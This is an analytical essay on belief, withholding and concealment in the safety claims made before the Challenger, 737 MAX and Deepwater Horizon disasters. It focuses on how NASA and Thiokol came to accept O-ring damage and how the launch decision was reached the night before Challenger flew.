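# Belief and Concealment in the Safety Claims before the Challenger, 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon Disasters

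## The three disasters, the safety claims and the inquiries

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Before each disaster, people with authority over the system had made safety claims, stating in public or in internal papers that it was safe enough to use. Commissions, congressional committees, regulators and courts later reviewed the warning signs that had existed at the time, and some of them asked whether the people who made the claims had believed them. The same question now arises about companies that develop artificial intelligence and publish their own accounts of how safe their models are. The older cases are useful for studying this question because investigators obtained internal records and questioned the people involved.

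### The accidents

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped lift the shuttle. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. Its seals, which included rubber O-rings, failed to contain the hot gas, and the escaping gas burned into the shuttle's external fuel tank.

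Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs equipped with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a pilot command. The Daily Herald reported that in each crash MCAS pushed the nose down after faulty readings from a single sensor, and that the pilots could not regain control.

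On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig operated by the contractor Transocean. Eleven men died, and the largest offshore oil spill in US history followed. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found that the cement BP and its contractor Halliburton had pumped into the bottom of the well had not sealed it. A negative pressure test lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The test that day had clearly shown a leak, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread the result.

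### What people said beforehand

The best-known assurance about the shuttle came on 4 July 1982, when President Ronald Reagan told the public after Columbia's fourth landing that the test flights were over. From the next flight, he said, the shuttles would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space" (Reagan Library, 1982). The assurance closest to the accident was an internal directive that Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, issued on 23 January 1986. It stated that Challenger's mission, 51-L, was ready to fly, subject to a satisfactory countdown and the closing of some open items, and it listed no problem with the boosters.

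The first formal assurance about the 737 MAX came from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified on 8 March 2017 that the aircraft met the government's safety rules. Boeing made its most quoted claim between the two crashes. About a month after the Lion Air crash, it assured the public in a press release that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, had edited and approved the text, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), which polices what companies tell investors.

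David Rainey, BP's vice president for exploration in the Gulf of Mexico, testified at a U.S. Senate hearing on offshore energy on 19 November 2009, five months before the Macondo blowout. He told the senators that offshore development had gone on for 50 years "in a way that is both safe and protective of the environment". In his prepared statement, he described releases of oil as rare and cited blowout preventers, the valves that close off a well in an emergency, among the technologies that had made them rarer.

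The exact wording matters because people remember assurances as stronger than they were. Opening a House hearing in June 2010, Representative Edward Markey said that for years the oil industry "swore this could never happen" (U.S. Congress, 2010). Rainey's claim was weaker, since he had called any release unacceptable, which concedes that some occur. Moore's directive was also conditional, and it concerned one vehicle on one launch, so investigators could compare it with the papers he had received. Reagan's speech was a political statement about a whole programme and gives investigators much less to check.

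### Four grades of belief

The question of whether people believed their safety claims has more possible answers than "honest" or "lying". A belief is sincere, as used here, if the speaker holds the claim to be true when making it, whether or not the evidence supports it. A manager who has studied good data can be sincere, and so can one who has dismissed every warning. A person can also make a claim despite serious doubts without lying in the ordinary sense. These distinctions matter in practice because the threat of punishment for lying does little to restrain someone who is confidently wrong.

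Four grades cover most of the cases:

1. Belief that the evidence supported. On the Rogers Commission's account, Moore declared the mission ready after a review whose papers contained nothing about O-ring trouble.
2. Belief kept by not looking, or by explaining evidence away. BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a "facially implausible theory" from experienced members of the Transocean crew to account for the failed pressure test.
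3. Assertion despite doubt. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised against the launch on the evening of 27 January 1986, then took part later that night in the management decision to recommend it.
4. Assertion known to be false. The nearest allegation concerns Muilenburg, who told analysts and reporters in April 2019 that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification, though the SEC says he was aware of information to the contrary.

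Most of these placements are open to dispute. Moore's depends on what he had been shown. The Rogers Commission found that he did not know about the launch constraint that a NASA manager had placed on the boosters after O-ring damage in 1985, or about the six consecutive waivers that had allowed flights to continue despite it. But the House Committee on Science and Technology, in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), disagreed with the commission about how widely the problem was known. It concluded that information about the flawed joint had reached all levels of shuttle management, including through at least one detailed briefing at headquarters, and that technical managers had failed to understand or fully accept how serious it was. Both findings can be true, since a senior official could have heard about O-ring erosion in general without learning of the constraint or the waivers.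 If the House committee is right, though, some of the confidence among senior managers seems to have depended more on explaining away evidence than on having good support for their beliefs.

Lund's testimony leaves unclear whether he believed the launch was safe. He was asked why he had changed his mind when a superior told him to put on his "management hat". He answered that NASA's reaction had pushed his team into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and that they could not prove it. He may have still thought the launch unwise but given way. Or he may have come to treat the lack of proof of danger as a reason to think the launch safe, in which case his belief was sincere but badly founded.

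Muilenburg's case is difficult legally as well as psychologically. The SEC's orders found that he and Boeing had violated antifraud rules through negligence, or lack of proper care, and both settled without admitting or denying the findings. A person can know a fact that undercuts a statement without knowing that the statement is false, particularly when the statement is as vague as a comparison with every other aeroplane.

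### Withholding is a separate question

Concealment means withholding or misdescribing information that the speaker knows others would want for judging safety. It often does not show that the speaker disbelieved the safety claim, because a person who is sure that a system is safe may see no reason to pass on an objection they consider settled.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, is the clearest case. At about 11:30 on the night before the launch, soon after Thiokol had withdrawn its advice to delay, he spoke by phone to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. He told Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention that he had just spent more than two hours discussing with Thiokol whether the boosters' seals would work in the cold. Mulloy testified that the matter belonged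 at his level of management, that it had been resolved, and that no launch rule required him to report it. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, was unconvinced and said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

Mulloy plainly withheld information from Aldrich, but he concealed it, in the sense defined above, only if he knew that Aldrich would want to hear it. The only evidence that he knew is his own word and the obvious importance of the subject. He also told the commission that everyone at NASA already knew about the O-ring problems, and pointed to the flight readiness records. The commissioners called this disturbing, because the readiness review for 51-L did not mention the problems.

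The omission in Boeing's press release is better documented. According to the SEC, the company left out that an internal safety review had found MCAS to be an ongoing "airplane safety issue". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing pays $200 million to settle SEC charges over 737 Max* (2022) that Boeing was already designing changes to the software when it issued the release. Inquiries can generally establish withholding more firmly than belief, because dated documents can show what a company had found, when it found it and what it then published. Investigators have no such record of what Muilenburg thought about the aircraft's safety when he approved the text.

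### How an organisation makes a false claim without a liar

Many safety claims have dozens of speakers, unlike the claims discussed so far, which each had one. NASA's readiness review shows how a group can make a false claim even when each member says only what they think is true.

The review moved upwards through four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. NASA project managers, at Level III, checked those certificates and added their own. The programme manager at Level II collected the results, and the associate administrator chaired the final conference at Level I. For 51-L, Joseph Kilminster signed Thiokol's certificate on 9 January, and he and Mulloy both signed an endorsement on 15 January. Neither document mentioned O-rings, nor did anything else in the several inches of paper from the chain of reviews.

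The commission did not conclude that the signatories had lied. Thiokol's managers and Marshall's project managers apparently did not believe the erosion was critical and thought the boosters had ample margin to fly with it, so they saw no open problem to report. Managers at each level signed off on the conclusion and passed it up without the reasons behind it. Moore and Aldrich, higher up, therefore received papers that showed no problems and had no stated reason to doubt them. Several Thiokol engineers did think the joint was dangerous in the cold, but they signed nothing. NASA as a whole thus wrongly declared the boosters ready, and quite possibly nobody who made the declaration knew it was wrong.

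Something similar happened between companies at Macondo. Lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that BP, Halliburton and Transocean had all failed to get key information to people who could have acted on it. Some of Halliburton's own laboratory tests had shown that the cement mixture was unstable, and the commission found that Halliburton did not appear to have meaningfully reviewed the data.

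A senior manager may also rely on subordinates less innocently, by never asking for the reasons behind a safety claim. He then cannot be caught stating something he knows to be false, and a long chain of signatures makes it easy not to ask. He would still believe the claim, but only because he had not looked into it, and outsiders would find this very hard to tell from honest reliance.

### The inquiries

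Most of what anyone knows about these beliefs comes from bodies whose main job was something else.

- Presidential commissions look for causes and recommend changes. They take testimony and can have tests carried out, but they punish nobody. In its letter to the President, the Rogers Commission described its objective as preventing a recurrence and reducing other risks. In the Deepwater Horizon inquiry many witnesses, including members of BP's well team, spoke voluntarily.
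- Congressional committees oversee agencies and can change laws and budgets. They hold public hearings and demand records. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, for *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), worked with about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.
- Company investigations serve the company's own need to learn what happened and to defend itself. They have the easiest access to staff and files, and the company chooses what to publish. BP released a report and let the commission's lawyers see supporting documents; the lawyers reached different conclusions.
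- Securities regulators protect investors. They can bring charges and agree penalties, which in the 737 MAX case came to $200 million for Boeing and $1 million for Muilenburg.
- Civil courts decide whether one party owes another compensation, and can order each side to hand over documents. A suit against Boeing over the Ethiopian crash was pending in federal court in Chicago when Clifford Law Offices, which represents the plaintiffs, published *Boeing Agrees to Pay $200 Million SEC Fine for Misleading Public* (2022).
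- Criminal juries decide whether prosecutors have proved a specific charge against a specific defendant, on a much stricter standard of proof, and they give no reasons. Many cases never reach one. Boeing resolved a criminal conspiracy charge through a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department, as Cooley PubCo noted in *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022).

These purposes affect the findings. Democratic staff alone wrote the House report on the 737 MAX. The House committee that examined Challenger had authorised the shuttle's funding for years, but it admitted that Congress had helped to create the pressure to fly more often. A commission looking for causes can also mistake ordinary practice for misconduct. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the Challenger launch as a case of organisational misconduct, and closely analysed the three most controversial rule violations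 in the Rogers Commission's first volume. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she reports that the actions turned out to be "completely in accordance with NASA rules". The commissioners had misjudged waivers, among other things. Waivers were a formal NASA procedure, so Mulloy's six in a row are weaker evidence of bad faith than they first appear.

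## How O-ring damage came to be accepted at NASA

Mulloy's six waivers came near the end of a series of decisions that began in 1977, when a test first showed that the booster joint did not behave as its designers had predicted. The Rogers Commission traced those decisions in a chapter of its report, *An Accident Rooted in History*, and blamed both NASA and Thiokol for coming to treat a design fault as an ordinary risk of flight. But at nearly every step, somebody had an engineering argument for going ahead. The main dispute about the case is whether the managers who relied on those arguments believed them.

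### The joint and its two seals

Thiokol sent each booster to Florida by rail in segments, and crews there stacked them. Where two segments met, at a "field joint", a tongue (the tang) on the rim of the upper segment fitted into a groove (the clevis) on the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap between the metal surfaces, and putty on the inner side shielded them from the heat of the burning fuel. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push on the putty and compress the air behind it, which would force the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it. If the primary ring failed, the gas would press the secondary ring into place in the same way. Another pair of seals protected the joint between the motor case and the nozzle.

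Nobody expected hot gas to touch the rubber, but it did in two ways. In erosion, a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and burned away part of a ring that had already sealed. In blow-by, gas got past a ring before it had sealed and left soot behind the ring. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, considered blow-by much more serious because the ring was then burning away before it had sealed.

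### A backup that might not work

In the 1977 test, Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing. The pressure bent the tang and the inner wall of the clevis apart, by up to 0.052 inches at the primary O-ring, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that it would press them together. This movement, called joint rotation, reduced the squeeze on both O-rings.

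*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, describes a disagreement over a test in which the O-rings leaked only in the last of 20 cycles of raising and releasing the pressure. Thiokol argued that the repeated cycling had damaged the rings and that the earlier cycles proved the joint was sound. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought the design needed changing. In January 1979 he drafted a memo, which his superior John Miller signed, calling Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to the memo.

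Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because full motors had not leaked when fired on the ground. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", which meant that losing both seals could destroy the shuttle but that the second seal backed up the first. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify that the second seal would work once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum.

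After more tests, Marshall accepted Ray's point and removed the R on 17 December 1982. The joint was now formally listed as one where the failure of a single seal could kill the crew. Programme rules required such systems to survive one failure, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks at NASA headquarters approved it in March 1983.

The managers' beliefs changed less than the official rating did. Glynn Lunney, then the programme manager in Houston, told the commission he had still assumed that both seals would work unless the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Mulloy shared that view. Weeks recalled thinking of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". If the backup worked in all but the worst case, a manager could sign the new rating and stay confident without contradiction. But when the chairman asked Lunney whether any experience had shown that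 the backup worked, he said he knew of none.

### Damage in flight

The first O-ring erosion occurred on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. A primary ring had burned to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the Challenger accident. Engineers blamed holes in the putty and planned to refrigerate it before assembly. Marshall notified headquarters but left the damage out of the top-level readiness review for the next flight.

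In February 1984, flight 41-B damaged O-rings in both a field joint and a nozzle joint, and this time the engineers set a limit. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held at about three times the motor's pressure, which left a margin of 0.005 inches. Marshall therefore recommended flying the next mission "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", although the original standard had allowed none.

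Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. After stacking a booster, crews pumped gas between the two rings to see whether they would hold. At low pressure, the putty alone could hold the gas and hide a faulty ring, so engineers raised the pressure in steps from 50 pounds per square inch to 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12 percent of flights at 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Mulloy and Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, testified that they had known the check could cause holes. They kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

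Flight 51-C lifted off on 24 January 1985 with its seals at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas blew past primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight, but it judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Thiokol did not expect a temperature change like the one Florida had just had, the worst on record, to recur soon, and the erosion was within past experience. Its engineers also took the damage to the secondary ring as evidence that the joint had a working backup.

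The worst case came from flight 51-B in April. When Thiokol took one of its nozzle joints apart in June, engineers found that the primary ring had never sealed. Erosion had removed 0.171 inches from the primary ring and 0.032 from the secondary. In February, Thiokol had predicted that nozzle joints would lose at most 0.070 and 0.004 inches respectively, according to the commission's chapter *The Silent Safety Program*. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until engineers solved the problem or could justify expecting that it would not recur, but he then waived it for each flight. He argued that the leak check on that joint had used only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty had hidden a ring that could never have sealed, and that a check at 200 would catch such a ring.

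Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why the failed prediction for the nozzle had not cast doubt on the prediction for the field joints. Mulloy answered that crews already checked the field joints at 200 pounds. His answer is coherent, but it meant that erosion at more than twice the predicted maximum changed the nozzle check but not the case for flying with the field joints.

### Vaughan's sequence

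In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Diane Vaughan (1998) describes a repeating pattern in this history, which she calls the normalization of deviance. The booster team first treated each new kind of damage as an increased risk. The team then analysed it, found a local cause, made a correction and reclassified the damage as normal and acceptable. That decision became the standard for judging the next incident.

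Diane Vaughan gives three reasons why NASA kept accepting O-ring damage. The calculations by the team responsible for the booster joint built up its members' shared belief in the joint. The wider culture of NASA and of engineering, including the pressure to keep flying, made the team's conduct seem proper to its members. And outsiders who might have objected depended on the team for information, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". The shuttle had about 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on summaries and could challenge only what the team showed them.

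Vaughan first suspected misconduct. From the commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recounts dropping that hypothesis in the thirteenth month of her research, when she found that the supposed violations had followed the rules. She then reconstructed the team's decisions from 1977 onwards. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews with many of the people involved.

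Much of this material dates from before the accident, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. It is good evidence of the reasons engineers and managers gave one another for flying, but weaker evidence of doubts they never wrote down.

### The case that managers played the problem down

The Rogers Commission concluded that as the joint problems grew, NASA "minimized them in management briefings and reports". The handling of flight 51-C supports this well. In February 1985 Mulloy took an 18-page analysis, which included the warning about cold, to a review at Marshall. Headquarters received only a one-page chart on 21 February, and it did not mention temperature. It listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had formally stopped counting on redundancy in the field joint two years earlier.

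In July, Marshall presented the 51-B damage to headquarters but did not mention that it far exceeded the predicted maximum, or list the launch constraint. A fuller briefing on 19 August covered the whole history of erosion and described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete from the conclusions a sentence saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Thiokol had already measured this effect in bench tests that moved the metal away from an O-ring as fast as it moves during a firing. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had still not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

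Thiokol's engineers were also writing warnings. On 31 July Boisjoly told Lund, the vice president of engineering, that flying on while studying the problem was a "mistakenly accepted position". If what happened to the 51-B nozzle joint happened to a field joint, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and lives could be lost. Three weeks later Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, called the problem "acute" and asked for thicker shims and larger O-rings as quick ways to reduce the risk. On 1 October Robert Ebeling opened a report on the company's seal task force with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying its work "by every possible means". Any explanation based on a shared culture has to account for why these men were alarmed, since they worked in the same culture as their managers and knew much of the same data.

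In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book, the philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) went further, arguing that calling the disaster a "mistake" makes it sound trivial and hides the people responsible. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a known defect, and NASA could have chosen to wait. Allinson argued that obeying the rules is no defence when lives are at stake, and that the failure to tell the crew was unconscionable. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, wrote after the accident of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

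Vaughan responds to the charge of secrecy by arguing that officials could miss information without anyone hiding it, because summaries leave things out, specialists use language that others cannot follow, and officials with too much paper read only some of it. She accepts that people should answer for the harm they cause, but objects that punishing them leaves their successors with the same reasons to make the same choices.

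The warnings fit her account better than they first seem to. The commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* quotes Boisjoly's testimony that he had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions, because tests showed that a ring kept contact during the first fraction of a second. Marshall officials also said they never saw the memos expressing alarm, which circulated inside Thiokol.

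Vaughan's claim that no rules were broken is less well supported. The commission cited a NASA requirement that project offices report launch constraints to Level II, the programme office in Houston, and Mulloy admitted that he had not told Level II directly. He had some excuse, because NASA's reporting rules were scattered across many documents and a change in 1983 had cut much of what Marshall had to send to Houston. He had also let headquarters hear about the damage itself. Still, the removed pages and the unreported constraint show that senior officials received less information than they needed, whatever Mulloy intended. Vaughan's evidence is more convincing on what the booster team believed than on whether it passed on enough information.

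### Columbia and the second warning

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Foam had been coming off the external tank for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the foam strikes and the O-ring damage had the same history. The design did not allow for either, and after each incident engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. The board likened the engineers' past experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit worse damage. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier losses of foam from the same place, and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

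The comparison with Columbia does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because by her own account she joined the accident board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report. But Columbia does raise the new question of why NASA accepted damage again, even though by 2003 an account of how it had persuaded itself to do so before Challenger had been public for 17 years.

The later managers seem to have been, if anything, more confident. The board found no record of growing concern about foam like the one the booster engineers had left. Even after the accident, the shuttle programme manager told reporters that foam was not a probable cause. He had an interest in saying so, but he seems to have believed it.

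The sincerity of NASA's managers excuses them less because they had been warned. The Rogers report had given them good reason to distrust conclusions that rested on earlier safe landings, yet NASA had never tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing. The managers therefore kept their belief by not investigating it. The board insisted that individuals remained accountable, however much their organisation had shaped their decisions.

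In 1981 or early 1984, a manager could accept a little O-ring erosion on the available analysis without much blame. By late August 1985, NASA headquarters had received the full record of damage, and Lund had Boisjoly's letter. The commission thought the August briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Anyone who knew what was in the briefing and still accepted the joint may have sincerely believed it was safe, but they had been warned.

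### Who believed the joint was safe by December 1985

Mulloy probably believed that the shuttle could fly safely while engineers worked on a better joint. On 11 December he told headquarters that the previous flight had produced no anomalies, although both its nozzle joints had eroded. He later explained that by then NASA expected erosion and no longer counted it as an anomaly. In an interview two years after his testimony, he said that if engineers had made a fatal error of judgment, it was accepting the damage on flight 51-B.

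Jesse Moore, who later declared Challenger ready, had heard about the O-ring damage at a review in July. He left thinking that the higher test pressure would reduce or eliminate erosion and leave a fairly good margin of safety. The commission judged that he was "obviously misled", but that nobody had intentionally deceived him. His confidence therefore rested on an incomplete account of the problem. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the backup seal was unreliable.

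Thiokol's documents are not a reliable record of what its staff thought. In December 1985, while the company was still looking for a fix, Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to mark the O-ring problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that the entry was an error and that he had rejected the request to close the problem.

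Lund's beliefs are harder to determine. He had written in August that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic, and had set up the task force to find a remedy. He may have believed there was still time to fix the joint, or he may have had doubts that he did not press.

Ebeling no longer believed the joint was safe to fly. He told colleagues on the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he admitted to the commission that he had not told "the right people". When the task force briefed Thiokol's management and Marshall in mid-January, it described its tests and long-term schedule but did not say the existing joint was too dangerous to fly.

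## What the managers saw on the night before the Challenger launch

Less than two weeks after that mid-January briefing, a weather forecast led Thiokol to advise NASA against a launch, which Aerossurance says the company had never done before. By midnight Thiokol had reversed its advice. The participants later testified at length, so it is possible to work out fairly closely what each of them had seen and heard when they decided.

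### From the forecast to the reversal

High crosswinds stopped the launch shortly after noon on 27 January 1986, and NASA moved it to 9:38 the next morning. At 2 p.m. the managers discussed how a freezing night would affect the drains, showers and fire-suppression water at the launch pad, but nobody mentioned the boosters. In Utah, Ebeling had heard the forecast and called Thiokol's seal engineers together. They agreed within an hour that the launch would be far colder than anything they had data for.

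Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project for Thiokol and was in Florida for the launch, obtained a forecast of 22°F for the overnight low and about 26°F at launch time. Other accounts give a launch-time forecast of 29°F or 31°F. Even the warmest of these was 22 degrees colder than at the coldest previous launch. McDonald told Ebeling to involve Lund because he wanted engineers rather than programme managers to decide on a safe temperature.

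A first call at 5:45 p.m. had a bad connection, and some people were missing. The main teleconference began at 8:45, with 34 people in Utah, Florida and Alabama. Boisjoly argued, as he later explained to the Rogers Commission, that the primary O-ring had to seal before joint rotation went too far. Thiokol's tests suggested that it would probably seal in the first 170 milliseconds, but that its chances were poorer over the next 160. Cold would slow the ring by hardening the rubber, reducing the squeeze on it and thickening the grease around it. He compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work.

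His main evidence came from flight 51-C, the launch at 53°F. Gas had blown past a primary ring on each booster and left grease "jet black" around 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of the other's. Lund then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Somebody on the line pointed out that flight 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75°F. Thiokol's own charts also showed no blow-by in four motors fired on the ground at between 47°F and 52°F. The engineers answered that the soot on 61-A was lighter and covered less of the joint, and that workers had packed the putty in the ground motors by a method they could not use on flight motors. But when asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not.

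George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. He later said he had been quoted out of context, but accepted that he might have used some of those words. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, at first supported his engineers, then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

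The Thiokol caucus lasted about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. By Boisjoly's account, none of the engineers spoke in favour of launching. Mason recalled being impressed by a test in which a ring had still sealed after technicians cut away 0.125 inches of it. The four vice presidents concluded that the primary ring could survive three times the worst earlier erosion, and that the secondary ring was in position to seal if the primary did not.

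In Florida, McDonald spent the break arguing with Mulloy and Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects. Reinartz had objected to the 53°F limit because he understood that the motor was qualified from 40°F to 90°F. McDonald replied that the forecast was below 40°F too, so that specification was also a reason to wait. Mulloy said that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would hardly cool in a few hours of extreme cold, however cold the seals got.

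At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The fax that followed conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and would take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive.

### Noticing and making sense

*Executives' Perceptual Filters* (1988), by the organisation theorists William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, divides perception into noticing, which is picking out some events from everything going on, and sensemaking, which is working out what those events mean and what to do about them. People's experience, roles and habits filter both. The blog post *Perceptual Filters* quotes an example from Starbuck's earlier work about a Swedish maker of railway carriages that regarded Sweden's railways as its whole market. After its main customer stopped buying, the company took nine years to discover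 foreign buyers who had probably been there all along.

Most of the mistakes on the teleconference were about evidence the participants had noticed. Mulloy and Hardy had the charts and discussed them for about two hours, but they disagreed with Boisjoly about what the soot meant. Boisjoly had inspected the recovered joints himself, and he saw the difference in soot between the two flights as physical evidence of how close 51-C had come to failing. Mulloy and Hardy counted two flights with blow-by, one cool and one warm, and concluded that temperature was not the cause.

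The ice inspection on the launch pad the next morning was a clearer case of people failing to notice a problem. The crew measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right booster, where the joint later failed, and about 25°F on the left. They did not report the readings because their job was to look for ice and no launch rule covered surface temperature.

Sometimes two people drew opposite conclusions from the same words. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, thought after the 5:45 call that Thiokol wanted a delay, while Reinartz testified that he had heard only questions that needed looking into. Just before the private discussion, McDonald remarked that the secondary ring was in position to seal. He later said he had meant to warn about the primary ring, which the leak check pushed to the wrong side of its groove. Hardy took the remark as support for launching.

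Perceptual filters explain such cases a little too easily, because they can be made to fit nearly any misjudgment after the fact. Reinartz also had a reason after the accident to remember the first call as mild. The commission's chronology records that Lovingood phoned him at about 6:30 and said they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. So whatever Reinartz had heard at 5:45, he knew before the main teleconference that his deputy took it much more seriously.

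Karl Weick's idea of sensemaking better explains why the discussion changed direction. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) argues that people have to act to understand a crisis, and that their actions change the crisis. He identifies commitment, capacity and expectations as influences on this process.

Thiokol's earlier statements had committed it to the view that the shuttle could fly with the joint. Boisjoly's first chart was unchanged from the August briefing in Washington, where it had helped explain why flights could continue. Marshall's managers could fairly ask why much the same data now supported the opposite conclusion. Expectations also mattered, because Lund was used to having to prove that the hardware was ready and did not notice that evening that Marshall now wanted proof that it was not.

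Marshall meant its objections to test Thiokol's reasoning, but they led to a new recommendation. Mulloy and Hardy then relied on that recommendation as the contractor's own judgment, although much of what reassured them came from their own argument. They did not know that Thiokol's top managers had been in the room in Utah or had overruled the engineers. To them, Thiokol appeared to have rechecked its data and changed its mind.

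### The flights that nobody plotted

Both sides argued from the flights on which something had gone wrong. Two plots from *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, show why this misled them. Cherry reprints the plots in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo course handout.

The first plot shows only the seven flights with heat damage to O-rings in the field joints. The coldest flight, 51-C at 53°F, had three damaged rings, the warmest, 61-A at 75°F, had two, and the five in between had one each. The points form a rough U, from which a viewer could reasonably conclude that damage happens at any temperature. Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot differently if only one ring had been damaged on 61-A, since the right-hand side of the U depends on that point.

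The second plot adds the flights without damage, and nearly all of the pattern comes from them. *The Challenger Accident* gives the counts for the 24 earlier flights:

| Temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with no recorded damage |
|---|---|---|
| Four coldest flights | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or warmer | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights out of 24 would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen after seeing the data. But it is still hard to conclude from the full table that temperature was irrelevant.

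People had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about damage. This error is common, and The Systems Thinker uses the teleconference to illustrate the traps in studying only failures. It was also a failure of noticing in Starbuck and Milliken's sense, made by both the engineers who opposed the launch and the managers who wanted to go ahead.

Dalal and his colleagues argued that even the full plot addressed only a preliminary question, and that the managers needed the probability of a catastrophic failure at 31°F. They estimated it from the earlier flights at 13 percent or more, compared with about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is shaky because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but no manager would knowingly have accepted a risk close to that.

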